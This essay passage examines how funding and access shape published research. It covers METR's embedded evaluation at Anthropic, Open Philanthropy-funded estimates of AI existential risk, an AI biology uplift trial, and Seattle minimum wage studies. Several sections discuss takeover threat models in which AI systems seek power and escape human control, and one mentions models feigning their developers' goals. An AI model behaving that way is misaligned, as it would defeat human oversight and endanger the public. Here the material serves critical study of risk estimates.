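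Anthropic published its terms on 15 October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees would get office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models would generally remain off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

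| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Anything except redacted material, and they can criticize the redactions publicly |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee on the risk assessment teams can see | Much the same as at the second level |

At the third level, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are a real improvement on those of the May review, when Anthropic could have blocked everything, and the November assessment, when it could remove any non-public information. McCandlish wrote that the November assessment was separate from the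 new arrangement, so its heavy redactions did not break the October promise.

Readers need to know which level applies to a report, because a favourable first-level report, which the developer has approved, could look identical to a third-level one, which needs no approval. Anthropic's post originally put SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, at the first level. Soni notes in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* that the company then deleted that detail and Reuters corrected its story to match. The detail may have been wrong, but without a replacement readers can't tell how freely SecureBio can publish. Each report could solve this by stating its own terms, as METR's do.

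Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its evaluators and ask them to leave, because it has no legal duty to admit auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

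### What employees can tell evaluators

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. The investigators at OpenAI spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had put together the data it gave them. A helpful employee can also tell evaluators which other documents to ask for, which is hard to work out from documents alone.

Employees who aren't sure what the confidentiality rules allow may say nothing. Reuters reports that on 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. Private interviews would help most if staff also knew beforehand what they were allowed to say. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. A rule like that protects employees better than a general promise of openness,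 because employees then know that answering the evaluator's questions is part of their job.

### Trade secrets and independence

Developers have good reason to worry about secrets, because an embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models and then go to work for a competitor. Reuters reports that the two sides discussed having employees watch evaluators as they work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but observers would make staff less candid, and the ban would make it harder for evaluators to compare companies. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems to have fewer drawbacks. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

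A developer can protect its secrets without approving a report's conclusions, because it can redact the secrets behind a finding and leave the finding in, as Charnock and colleagues propose. Anthropic argues that it should approve reports by new evaluators because they are still learning how its models operate. A new evaluator might give away a secret by accident or misunderstand a safeguard, but the developer can redact the secret and answer the misunderstanding in public, as the companies did when the Government Accountability Office printed their replies.

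Deciding what to do is harder when the secret is the evidence. McCandlish's argument has some force here. If METR is right that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, a detailed explanation could help every other developer do the same. Anthropic also let METR publish an uncomfortable headline, so it wasn't simply hiding bad news. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any evidence about how fast AI is improving, and the company making it benefits commercially from the secrecy.

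In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the basis for its redactions. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full assessment or the missing information. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off". A parliamentary committee may be poorly suited to keeping trade secrets, but Britain's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. The institute could read the full assessment and tell the committee whether it agrees with METR. The public would then have two independent judgements of the redacted evidence, and competitors would learn very little.

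## Philanthropic funders and the AI risk estimates they pay for

Most foundations that pay for research on AI risk favor high estimates, so the test of their openness is whether they publish low ones. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for, published or rewarded several estimates well below those of its own staff. It is much harder to tell whether the foundation has supported the case for a low estimate as generously as the case for a high one.

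### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will seek power, escape human control and cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event, such as extinction, that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Joseph Carlsmith worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, but the estimate was his own. He split the scenario into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

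Carlsmith wrote that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it, and that he was himself "heavily selected for concern about this issue", since he had chosen to work on it at Open Philanthropy. He tried to allow for this bias in his numbers but admitted that it was difficult.

Even so, his 5% was low by his colleagues' standards. A forum thread, *Question just to double-check*, quotes an earlier survey in which four Open Philanthropy staff estimated the chance that AI would leave the future drastically worse than it could have been. They answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. That question was broader than Carlsmith's, and only four people answered it, but a foundation that wanted to publicize its staff's most alarming view could have found a much higher estimate than his.

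Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review the report. Carlsmith posted links to 12 reviews, some with his replies, and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. An academic economist wrote another review but declined to have it made public in that form, so the reviewer, not the sponsor, kept that disagreement private.

Some reviewers thought the method made the risk look too small. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, objected that the report lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when it could have listed what must go right for humanity to reach safety. If safety depends on six things, each with an independent 90% chance of going right, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 47%. Multiplying the probabilities of six things that must all go wrong usually gives a small number, because each extra premise lowers the product. Carlsmith had warned about this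 himself, and noted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises were false.

### The same premises, with professional forecasters

The most direct challenge to Carlsmith's number came from *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had 21 of them review the report and estimate the probabilities of the same premises. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform and made final estimates in May 2023. The table gives the medians of those final estimates.

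| Premise (by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
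| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would have strong reasons to build powerful systems that are hard to make safe. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. But they were far more confident that people would then contain the damage. Their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%.

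Part of that gap comes from the last premise, that it would be a catastrophe for people to permanently lose power to AI systems. Whether it would be depends partly on one's values, and a good record at predicting elections doesn't make someone a better judge of that. Without this premise, the products are 5.4% and 0.5%, which differ by a factor of about 10 instead of 25.

The superforecasters' answers also depended on how Good Judgment asked the question. When asked directly for the chance that all six premises were true, they gave 1%, but their median answers for the separate premises multiply to 0.2%. Some of this gap arises because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that AI beyond human control would cause an existential catastrophe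 by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. A sponsor could accurately cite 0.2%, 1% or 2.4% from the forecasters' answers.

Carlsmith published the results, including a spreadsheet of the individual forecasts, although the forecasters' estimate of 1% was less than a tenth of his own at the time. He moved his estimate only "somewhat" towards theirs, because the written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far the forecasters' skill extended to questions about the distant future, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers. But he acknowledged that numbers higher than his would have made him more confident, so to be consistent he had to become less confident when theirs were lower.

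### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar split in a larger group. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

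Neither side persuaded the other much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everybody else was, as people might if they mostly discuss the subject with those who share their concern. There may also have been less debate than the four-month period suggests, since one participant recalled hardly any in his or her subgroup.

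Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament. In December 2022, after the forecasts were submitted but before the institute published its write-up, the foundation recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. The institute therefore published estimates far below those of Open Philanthropy while depending on it for money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the institute a further $75,000 prize and called the tournament the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

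Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. On three standard language-model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

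The four questions are weak evidence that the experts were right about extinction, because all four measured roughly the same thing, the speed of AI progress, and so are closer to one surprise than four. Both groups also expected too much of green technology, and the experts were further off on the cost of clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

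The pace of AI progress doesn't directly explain the low estimates in Good Judgment's exercise either. By May 2023 the superforecasters already gave an 80% chance that people would be able to build the relevant systems. Raising that to 100% would lift the product of their probabilities for all the premises only from 0.21% to 0.26%. To matter more, faster progress would have to affect the later premises, for example by leaving people less time to notice a dangerous system and stop it.

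### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its estimates about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, wrote that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgements that others had not examined enough. He thought it possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and said the fund wanted to find out quickly because the answer would affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

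The fund stated its estimates in advance, which very few funders do:

| Statement | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it past |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop human-level AI by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | 3% or 75% |
| People will develop human-level AI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 3% or 75% |
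| People will develop human-level AI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

To win the largest prize on the risk of catastrophe, an optimist needed much weaker evidence than a pessimist, measured by the change in odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Moving from 15% to 3% divides the odds by about 5.7, while moving from 15% to 75% multiplies them by 17.

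The fund itself would judge whether an entry had changed its mind. Beckstead conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in this area would admit to a mistake. He therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment, to review some entries and award at least $200,000 to an entrant whom the fund had wrongly passed over for one of the largest prizes.

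Readers of the announcement found other weaknesses. The fund did not promise to read every entry and would rely partly on trusted people to point out good ones. One commenter replied that half of the winners in an earlier Open Philanthropy contest had attracted almost no attention on the forum, so a funder relying on popularity could have missed them. Another pointed out that a prize for crossing a threshold rewards one-sided arguments, because an entrant with good evidence in both directions would do best to present only the evidence for one side. A third thought the strongest objections might be out of scope, such as the argument that AI is dangerous but donors can do little about it.

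FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid, so nobody learned how well the competition would have worked.

Open Philanthropy presented its own 2023 contest as the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's, with much less money. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000:

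- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.
- Quintin Pope won $50,000 for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour.
- David Wheaton won $37,500 for putting the chance that a model will pretend to share its developers' goals, by default, at less than 1%.
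- Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from the record of comparable events.
- Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from causing an existential catastrophe.
- Alex Bates won $25,000 for arguing that a proper treatment of uncertainty lowers the estimated risk, although several readers disputed the way he averaged the estimates.

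Open Philanthropy gave prizes to people who disagreed with it. Schukraft, who organized the contest, noted that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. But when a reader asked how much the foundation's views had changed, he replied that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the foundation's staff did not share a single view. Other readers asked which arguments had changed a judge's mind and how, but the announcement had said only that judges found some arguments in each entry much more convincing than others.

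Unlike the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy had not published a starting estimate with thresholds for what would count as a change, so outsiders could not tell whether the judges had moved from, say, 20% to 15% or had not moved at all. Neither contest led a funder to publish a revised estimate. The clearest published change in any of these estimates is Carlsmith's, from 5% to more than 10%, before either contest began.

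An innocent explanation is that foundation staff who have read about a subject for years have probably seen most of the arguments already, and a good summary of a familiar argument shouldn't change their minds much. Several commenters were also unimpressed by the winning essay on financial markets, because they thought it was obvious that investors weren't expecting transformative AI.

### A laboratory trial

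Experiments can produce findings that foundation staff haven't already heard. One major worry about AI is that it could help untrained people carry out dangerous laboratory work. Before 2026, most public trials of whether it could had participants plan or look up information on a computer, and the few held in real laboratories were small or short.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted standard laboratory tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters turned off. The internet-only group gave the trial a comparison that the Government Accountability Office's chatbot tests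 lacked.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI gave no detectable advantage. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters had predicted higher success rates, 27% with AI and 12% without it.

Hardly anyone in the trial completed the tasks, with or without AI, so both of the forecasters' predicted success rates were far too high. The trial provides much weaker evidence against their implied prediction that AI would multiply the chance of success by 2.25, because its 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

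Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through nearly every stage of the work. Using data from the same 153 people, someone could support a low estimate of the danger by quoting the main result, in which the AI group did slightly worse, or a high one by quoting the 1.4.

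The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum represents AI developers, who would generally benefit from a reassuring result. Sentinel Bio funds work on biological threats, and an alarming result would have strengthened the case for that work. The sponsors advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff at six AI companies, including the three whose models were in the trial, also helped with the design or operations.

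Before publication, a ten-member advisory board considered whether the results could help someone do harm, then authorized their release. Two sponsors, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board and so had a say in whether the findings appeared, although two seats out of ten would not amount to a veto if the board decided by majority. Their influence is also less of a concern because each would probably have been unhappy with a different result.

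Preregistration left the sponsors less room to influence the headline result. The team publicly recorded the main measure before the participants started. It later changed the statistical test and the pass mark for one task, but did so before the people analysing the data knew who had used AI. The nonprofit that ran the trial released the result and its analysis code in February 2026. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the disappointing main result first, then the signs of a smaller benefit, and explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the outcome.

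Unlike the prize essays, the trial seems to have changed some estimates. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote for METR that it had led several people to revise their estimates of the current risk "somewhat downwards". He didn't say who they were or how much their estimates changed. At $1.9 million, the trial cost more than eight times as much as all six prizes in Open Philanthropy's contest. It also had an advantage over any essay about 2070, because the forecasters had made numerical predictions and learned within months that they were wrong.

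The estimate applies to mid-2025 models, and today's are far more capable. Four new models came out during the trial. Righetti proposed repeating such trials about twice a year. If sponsors pay for a repeat only when they expect a particular result, the series could mislead readers even if every trial in it is sound.

### Who gets funded, and for which arguments

The foundations' critics argue that bias enters through the choice of people and ideas to support, and mostly don't accuse the foundations of hiding results. As in Holman and Bruner's simulation, that choice could distort a field even if every researcher in it is honest.

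The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that able people, many of them salaried, have spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, while no comparable group has worked on the case that it isn't. A reader who finds the first case more convincing may therefore be responding to the amount of work behind it.

Looking harder for arguments on one side could shift a reader's risk estimate a lot, even if every published argument is sound and nobody suppresses any. Suppose there are 20 sound arguments that the risk is high and 20 that it is low, and each should raise or lower the odds by a factor of 1.2. A reader who starts at 5% and weighs all 40 should end at 5%. But if funded researchers have found 15 of the alarming arguments and only five of the reassuring ones, a reader who weighs everything in print will multiply the odds by 1.2 a net ten times and end at about 25%. The reader could correct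 for this by asking how hard people had looked on each side, but that is difficult to measure.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that prominent estimates of existential risk are exaggerated and rest on thin evidence. He is also concerned that much of the influential work appears in reports and blog posts that have not had ordinary academic review. In its defence, Open Philanthropy asked Thorstad to review Carlsmith's report, and his review is public. This is a better response to the charge of ignoring critics than to Sempere's criticism, because a foundation can invite a sceptic to comment on a long report without ever paying for a sceptical report of the same length.

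*Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, argued that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on one set of assumptions about technology and the value of the far future, which most of humanity doesn't share. When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that they had faced pressure not to publish it, partly from people who feared that funders in the effective altruism movement would stop supporting Cremer, Kemp or their institutions. Donors in the movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good, have provided much of the money for work on AI risk.

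Those fears are not evidence that any funder would have withdrawn money. But in a field with only a few large donors, a rumour about one of them could lead many people to soften or drop their papers, perhaps without the donor ever finding out.

The funders' best reply is that they have sought disagreement. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that the foundation wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI". In response to the complaint that experts who think the subject is silly never explain why, Beckstead hoped that a prize of up to $1.5 million would show whether they had good arguments or only claimed to. It was a fair test, but unfortunately FTX's collapse ended it.

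Open Philanthropy had already asked academics to review two earlier reports by Tom Davidson, one on when human-level AI might arrive and the other on whether it could make the economy grow explosively. It published the reviews, including one by Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist, who put the chance of explosive growth at "Like 0% low". A commenter on the Future Fund's competition argued that experts would be more willing to enter if the funders first explained why such reviews had made so little difference. Davidson replied that he had answered the reviewers in writing, and that they had been more positive about his work than the commenter's quotations suggested. The reviewers praised the reports' care and clarity, but some still thought the conclusions badly wrong, so both the commenter and Davidson seem to have been right.

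It is therefore fairly clear that Open Philanthropy publishes work that disagrees with its own views. The equivalent for a drug company would be publishing its failed trials.

The evidence about disagreement that nobody commissioned is much weaker. A contest pays people after they have done the work, and most entrants get nothing. Open Philanthropy's $225,000 in prizes comes to about $1,700 for each of the 135 entries, which might cover a week or two of a researcher's time. Carlsmith, by contrast, could write his report as part of his job. Someone with a promising argument that the risk is low would need a similar salary to develop it as fully, and a small chance of winning $50,000 is a poor substitute.

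The $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute is the best evidence against the critics, because the sum was large and the institute had no obvious reason to produce alarming numbers. But the institute mainly collects and compares people's judgements. It can establish that superforecasters think the risk is low without developing the arguments for that view, and Carlsmith's response shows how easily someone can set aside a number when the arguments behind it don't persuade him.

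This imbalance may not be the funders' fault, because the case for a low estimate could be shorter. Carlsmith himself felt the force of one sceptical argument, that detailed stories about the distant future usually turn out to be wrong. Writing that down doesn't take a year of paid work. If most of the good sceptical arguments are like this, equal funding for both sides would still produce much more writing about the danger.

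To tell whether sceptical researchers had a harder time getting funded than others with similar qualifications, outsiders would need to know which proposals the foundations rejected. A list of those proposals, sorted by whether the work seemed likely to raise or lower the estimated risk, would show this, but it would leave out everyone who never applied because they expected to be refused.

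## Weighing reports that conflict

A foundation that fears AI and a company that sells it could each pay for a careful report on the same model and get opposite answers. Averaging the two answers favours whichever sponsor exaggerates more. It is better to compare how likely each finding was to be published if the risk is high with how likely it was if the risk is low.

### Allowing for what a sponsor would have published

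Bayes's rule tells the reader to multiply the odds that the risk is high by the ratio of those two likelihoods. If the sponsor publishes everything, each likelihood is just the chance that the study would give that result. If the sponsor is selective, the reader should divide each one by the chance that the sponsor would have published at all:

adjusted likelihood = P(result, given the risk) / P(sponsor publishes, given the risk)

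Suppose, as in the earlier example of silent companies, that a study gives a bad result 80% of the time if a model's risk is high and 20% of the time if it is low. The reader starts with a 50% probability that the risk is high and then sees a good result.

If the sponsor publishes everything, that result had a 20% chance of appearing if the risk is high and an 80% chance if it is low. The odds of high risk fall to a quarter of what they were, so the reader should move from 50% to 20%. If the sponsor publishes only good news, its chance of publishing is also 20% if the risk is high and 80% if it is low. Dividing the chance of the result by the chance of publication gives 1 in both cases, because this sponsor never publishes any other kind of result. The reader should therefore stay at 50%, even if the study was just as careful.

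Many sponsors are probably somewhere in between. A sponsor that publishes all its good results and a quarter of its bad ones has a 40% chance of publishing if the risk is high (20% plus a quarter of 80%) and an 85% chance if it is low.

| What the sponsor publishes | Chance of high risk after a good result | Chance of high risk after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 80% |
| All good results and a quarter of bad ones | 35% | 89% |
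| Only good results | 50% | Never published |

The division is exactly right for a sponsor that keeps running studies until it gets one it is willing to publish. If the reader knows that the sponsor ran only one study, the division discounts a good result too much. That result should lower the estimate to 20% even if the sponsor would have hidden a bad one, because the reader would have noticed if nothing had been published. Readers of AI reports will need to divide more often than readers of drug trials, because many AI tests are much cheaper to repeat.

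To combine two reports, the reader multiplies the odds of high risk by both ratios. Suppose a developer of the in-between kind publishes a good result, which divides the odds by about 1.9, and a critic who publishes everything reports a bad one, which multiplies the odds by 4. A reader who started at 50% should end at about 68%. If the critic instead withholds three-quarters of its reassuring results, the two reports cancel out. This assumes that the reports' errors are independent. If both rely on the same data, the reader should not count those data twice.

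### Findings against the sponsor's interest

The table also shows that a bad result can be stronger evidence when it comes from a sponsor that usually hides bad results. It raises the estimate to 89%, compared with 80% if the sponsor publishes everything. If the risk were low, the selective sponsor would probably have had a good result to publish instead.

A sponsor's private figures can be useful for a similar reason. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), David Michaels describes a safe level that West Virginia set in 2002 for certain perfluorinated chemicals in drinking water. The state followed the advice of a firm working for the chemical company DuPont, and the level was 150 times the one DuPont used internally. DuPont had no obvious reason to make its internal limit too strict, so a reader who knew both figures should have preferred the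 internal one.

This reasoning fails if the reader has misjudged what the sponsor wants. The Atomic Energy Commission needed a frightening estimate for its insurance law, and AI developers may want their models to seem powerful. It also fails if the news would have come out anyway, as with some of OpenAI's incidents, or if a sponsor admits a small fault to make a larger claim more believable. A candid sponsor can also be wrong, as NASA's analysts probably were about Apollo. Finally, a sponsor deserves no extra credit for an unwelcome report it had no power to stop.

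### Seattle's minimum wage

In June 2017 two teams of economists published conflicting reports on Seattle's minimum wage. The city was raising it towards $15 an hour. It had gone from $9.47 to as much as $11 in April 2015 and as much as $13 in January 2016. A team at the University of California, Berkeley found that the increases had raised pay in restaurants without reducing employment. About a week later, a University of Washington team reported that hourly pay in low-wage jobs had risen by about 3% but hours had fallen by 9%. According to Fortune (2017), this cost the average low-wage worker $125 a month.

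It is hard to tell who sponsored each study. Fortune wrote that the city had commissioned the Washington study. According to HeraldNet's *Dueling studies renew debate over Seattle’s $15 minimum wage*, the mayor's spokesman said that the city had paid for other reports by the same team but not this one. In the final version, Jardim, Long and colleagues (2022) thank the city and several foundations for funding the wider project. The Berkeley report stated that it was prepared at the mayor's request, but Michael Reich, who led it, wrote in *UC Berkeley and the UW reports* (2017) that the city hadn't paid for it. The city therefore seems to have requested the favourable report without paying for it, and to have at least helped fund the team that produced the unfavourable one.

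HeraldNet reports that the mayor's office had seen a draft of the Washington study and asked Reich to review it. The Daily Signal's *Emails Show Seattle Mayor's Office Manipulated a Minimum Wage Study* quotes a mayoral aide telling Reich to "leave the critique of the UW study until later", so that the good news wouldn't draw attention to the bad. A group that opposes minimum wage increases obtained the emails. The quoted messages show the mayor's staff managing publicity but don't show them changing an estimate.

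Sponsorship gives little reason to trust the Washington report more than the Berkeley one. The Washington report went against the city's interest, but there is no sign that the city could have stopped it. The Berkeley result was easier to predict. According to a newspaper's count cited by HeraldNet, a Berkeley centre with which Reich was affiliated had produced at least six studies of local minimum wages, all favourable. The increases may all have been good ideas, but a reader who knew that record would have learned little from another favourable result.

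The data and methods explain much more of the disagreement. Both teams used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other places that had followed the same trends as Seattle before the increase. They applied it to different jobs:

| | Berkeley | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Food services, at all wages | All industries, mainly jobs paying under $19 an hour, at businesses with one site |
| Main measures | Pay and number of jobs | Pay, number of jobs and hours |
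| Places compared with Seattle | Across the United States | Elsewhere in Washington State |
| Data end | First quarter of 2016 | Third quarter of 2016 |

In a comparison prepared for the Utah Legislature, Berkeley's figures imply that a 10% rise in the minimum wage raised pay in limited-service restaurants, such as fast-food outlets, by about 2.3%. Employment there fell by about 0.6%, which was not statistically significant.

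The Washington team got much the same result as Berkeley when it studied the same kind of jobs. According to the Washington Research Council's *Novel research adds to our understanding of Seattle’s minimum wage*, the team's estimate for restaurant jobs at all wages was close to zero. The losses were larger when it looked only at low-paid restaurant jobs, or counted hours instead of people. The team found weak evidence of losses after the first increase and stronger evidence after the second. As SCC Insight's *New report on effect of minimum wage* (2017) noted, Berkeley's data ended when the minimum wage had only just reached $13.

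Reich thought the Washington team's $19 cut-off had created much of the loss. If the city's boom raised a job's pay from $18 to $20, it counted as a lost low-wage job. Between 2014 and 2016, the number of jobs paying under $19 at single-site businesses fell by about 6,000, while the number at all wages rose by about 44,000. Reich also objected that leaving out businesses with several sites had removed 48% of the city's low-paid workers. A cook's move from a small café to a better-paid job at a chain would look like a job loss. The Washington team replied that its data on individual workers were far more detailed than Berkeley's.

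A 9% fall in hours for a 3% rise in pay is a ratio of about 3, roughly ten times what Reich considered normal. Andrews and Kasy's estimates suggest that journals publish too many studies finding job losses, which makes a ratio of 3 look even more unusual. An unusual result isn't necessarily wrong, particularly when it comes from better data. The Economic Policy Institute's *The “high road” Seattle labor market* criticized the Washington team's data and methods. Unions help fund the institute, so it had an interest in the answer, but readers could check its objections.

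The Washington team later moved closer to its critics' position. In *Minimum Wage Increases, Wages, and Low-Wage Employment*, Jardim, Long and colleagues revised their estimate of the fall in hours to 6–7%. In the 2022 version, they accepted that some jobs had simply moved above the cut-off and that their citywide analysis probably overstated the losses. They found no significant effect on the total pay of low-wage workers.

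Jardim, Long and colleagues also followed workers who already had low-wage jobs when the minimum rose. *Minimum Wage Increases and Individual Employment Trajectories* found that these workers earned more overall, and the 2022 version puts the gain at $10–12 a week by the end of the period. But employers hired fewer new workers into low-wage jobs. The same team, using the same state's records, had therefore found both a loss of $125 a month and a small gain, depending on which workers it counted, and sponsorship can hardly explain that difference.

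A jointly funded study might have settled some of this sooner. Michaels praises the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US environmental regulator and the car industry, because the two sponsors' biases can offset each other.

### Should reviewers mark a study down for its funding?

Few readers have time to examine every dispute as closely as Seattle's, so a simple rule, such as marking down industry-funded studies, is attractive. In 2013, two editorials for Cochrane debated whether to add funding to the standard list of possible sources of bias that its reviewers use to grade trials.

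Lisa Bero argued that reviewers should count industry funding against a trial, because industry-funded trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do, and the usual checks on methods don't explain why. Jonathan Sterne, a medical statistician at the University of Bristol, argued that a well-run trial shouldn't be marked down because of who paid for it. He reasoned that money can distort a trial only through something that somebody does, such as choosing a poor comparison or hiding an outcome, so reviewers should look for those faults directly.

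Cochrane's 2017 review supports Bero's point about the usual checks. But if the bias comes from trials that a company never published, marking down the published ones doesn't recover the missing results. A reviewer who marks down the published trials and also corrects for missing ones may count the same bias twice. A blanket penalty also treats a company that publishes everything like one that publishes only favorable results, so it gives neither a reason to be open. Sterne and colleagues did not add an item for funding when they revised the checklist in 2019.

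Knowing who funded a study is most useful when the reader can't see what the funder did. If the reader has only the finished article, the funder's name may be the best available clue to what is missing. The name adds little when a company registered a trial in advance and reported the measures it had planned. Oostrom found no average sponsorship effect among such trials.

### How readers respond to funding and silence

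Experiments suggest that readers take account of funding, though not always. For *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues wrote summaries of imaginary trials of three made-up drugs and randomly varied the trials' quality and funding. They approached 503 physicians, according to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, and 269 took part, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

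The physicians trusted better trials more, but they trusted company-funded trials less at every level of quality. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after one funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Discounting even an excellent trial is partly reasonable, because a company can choose which of its excellent trials to publish.

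Other doctors reacted less. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a similar experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable they judged a trial, although they were more critical of positive results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on family doctors' confidence.

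Readers seem worse at judging missing information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), pairs of people played a game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to the other or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when they heard nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information predicted this accurately, and withheld more when they expected less suspicion. Readers of AI companies' reports get little feedback, because companies rarely reveal later what they left out.

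### How much trust a conflict of interest costs

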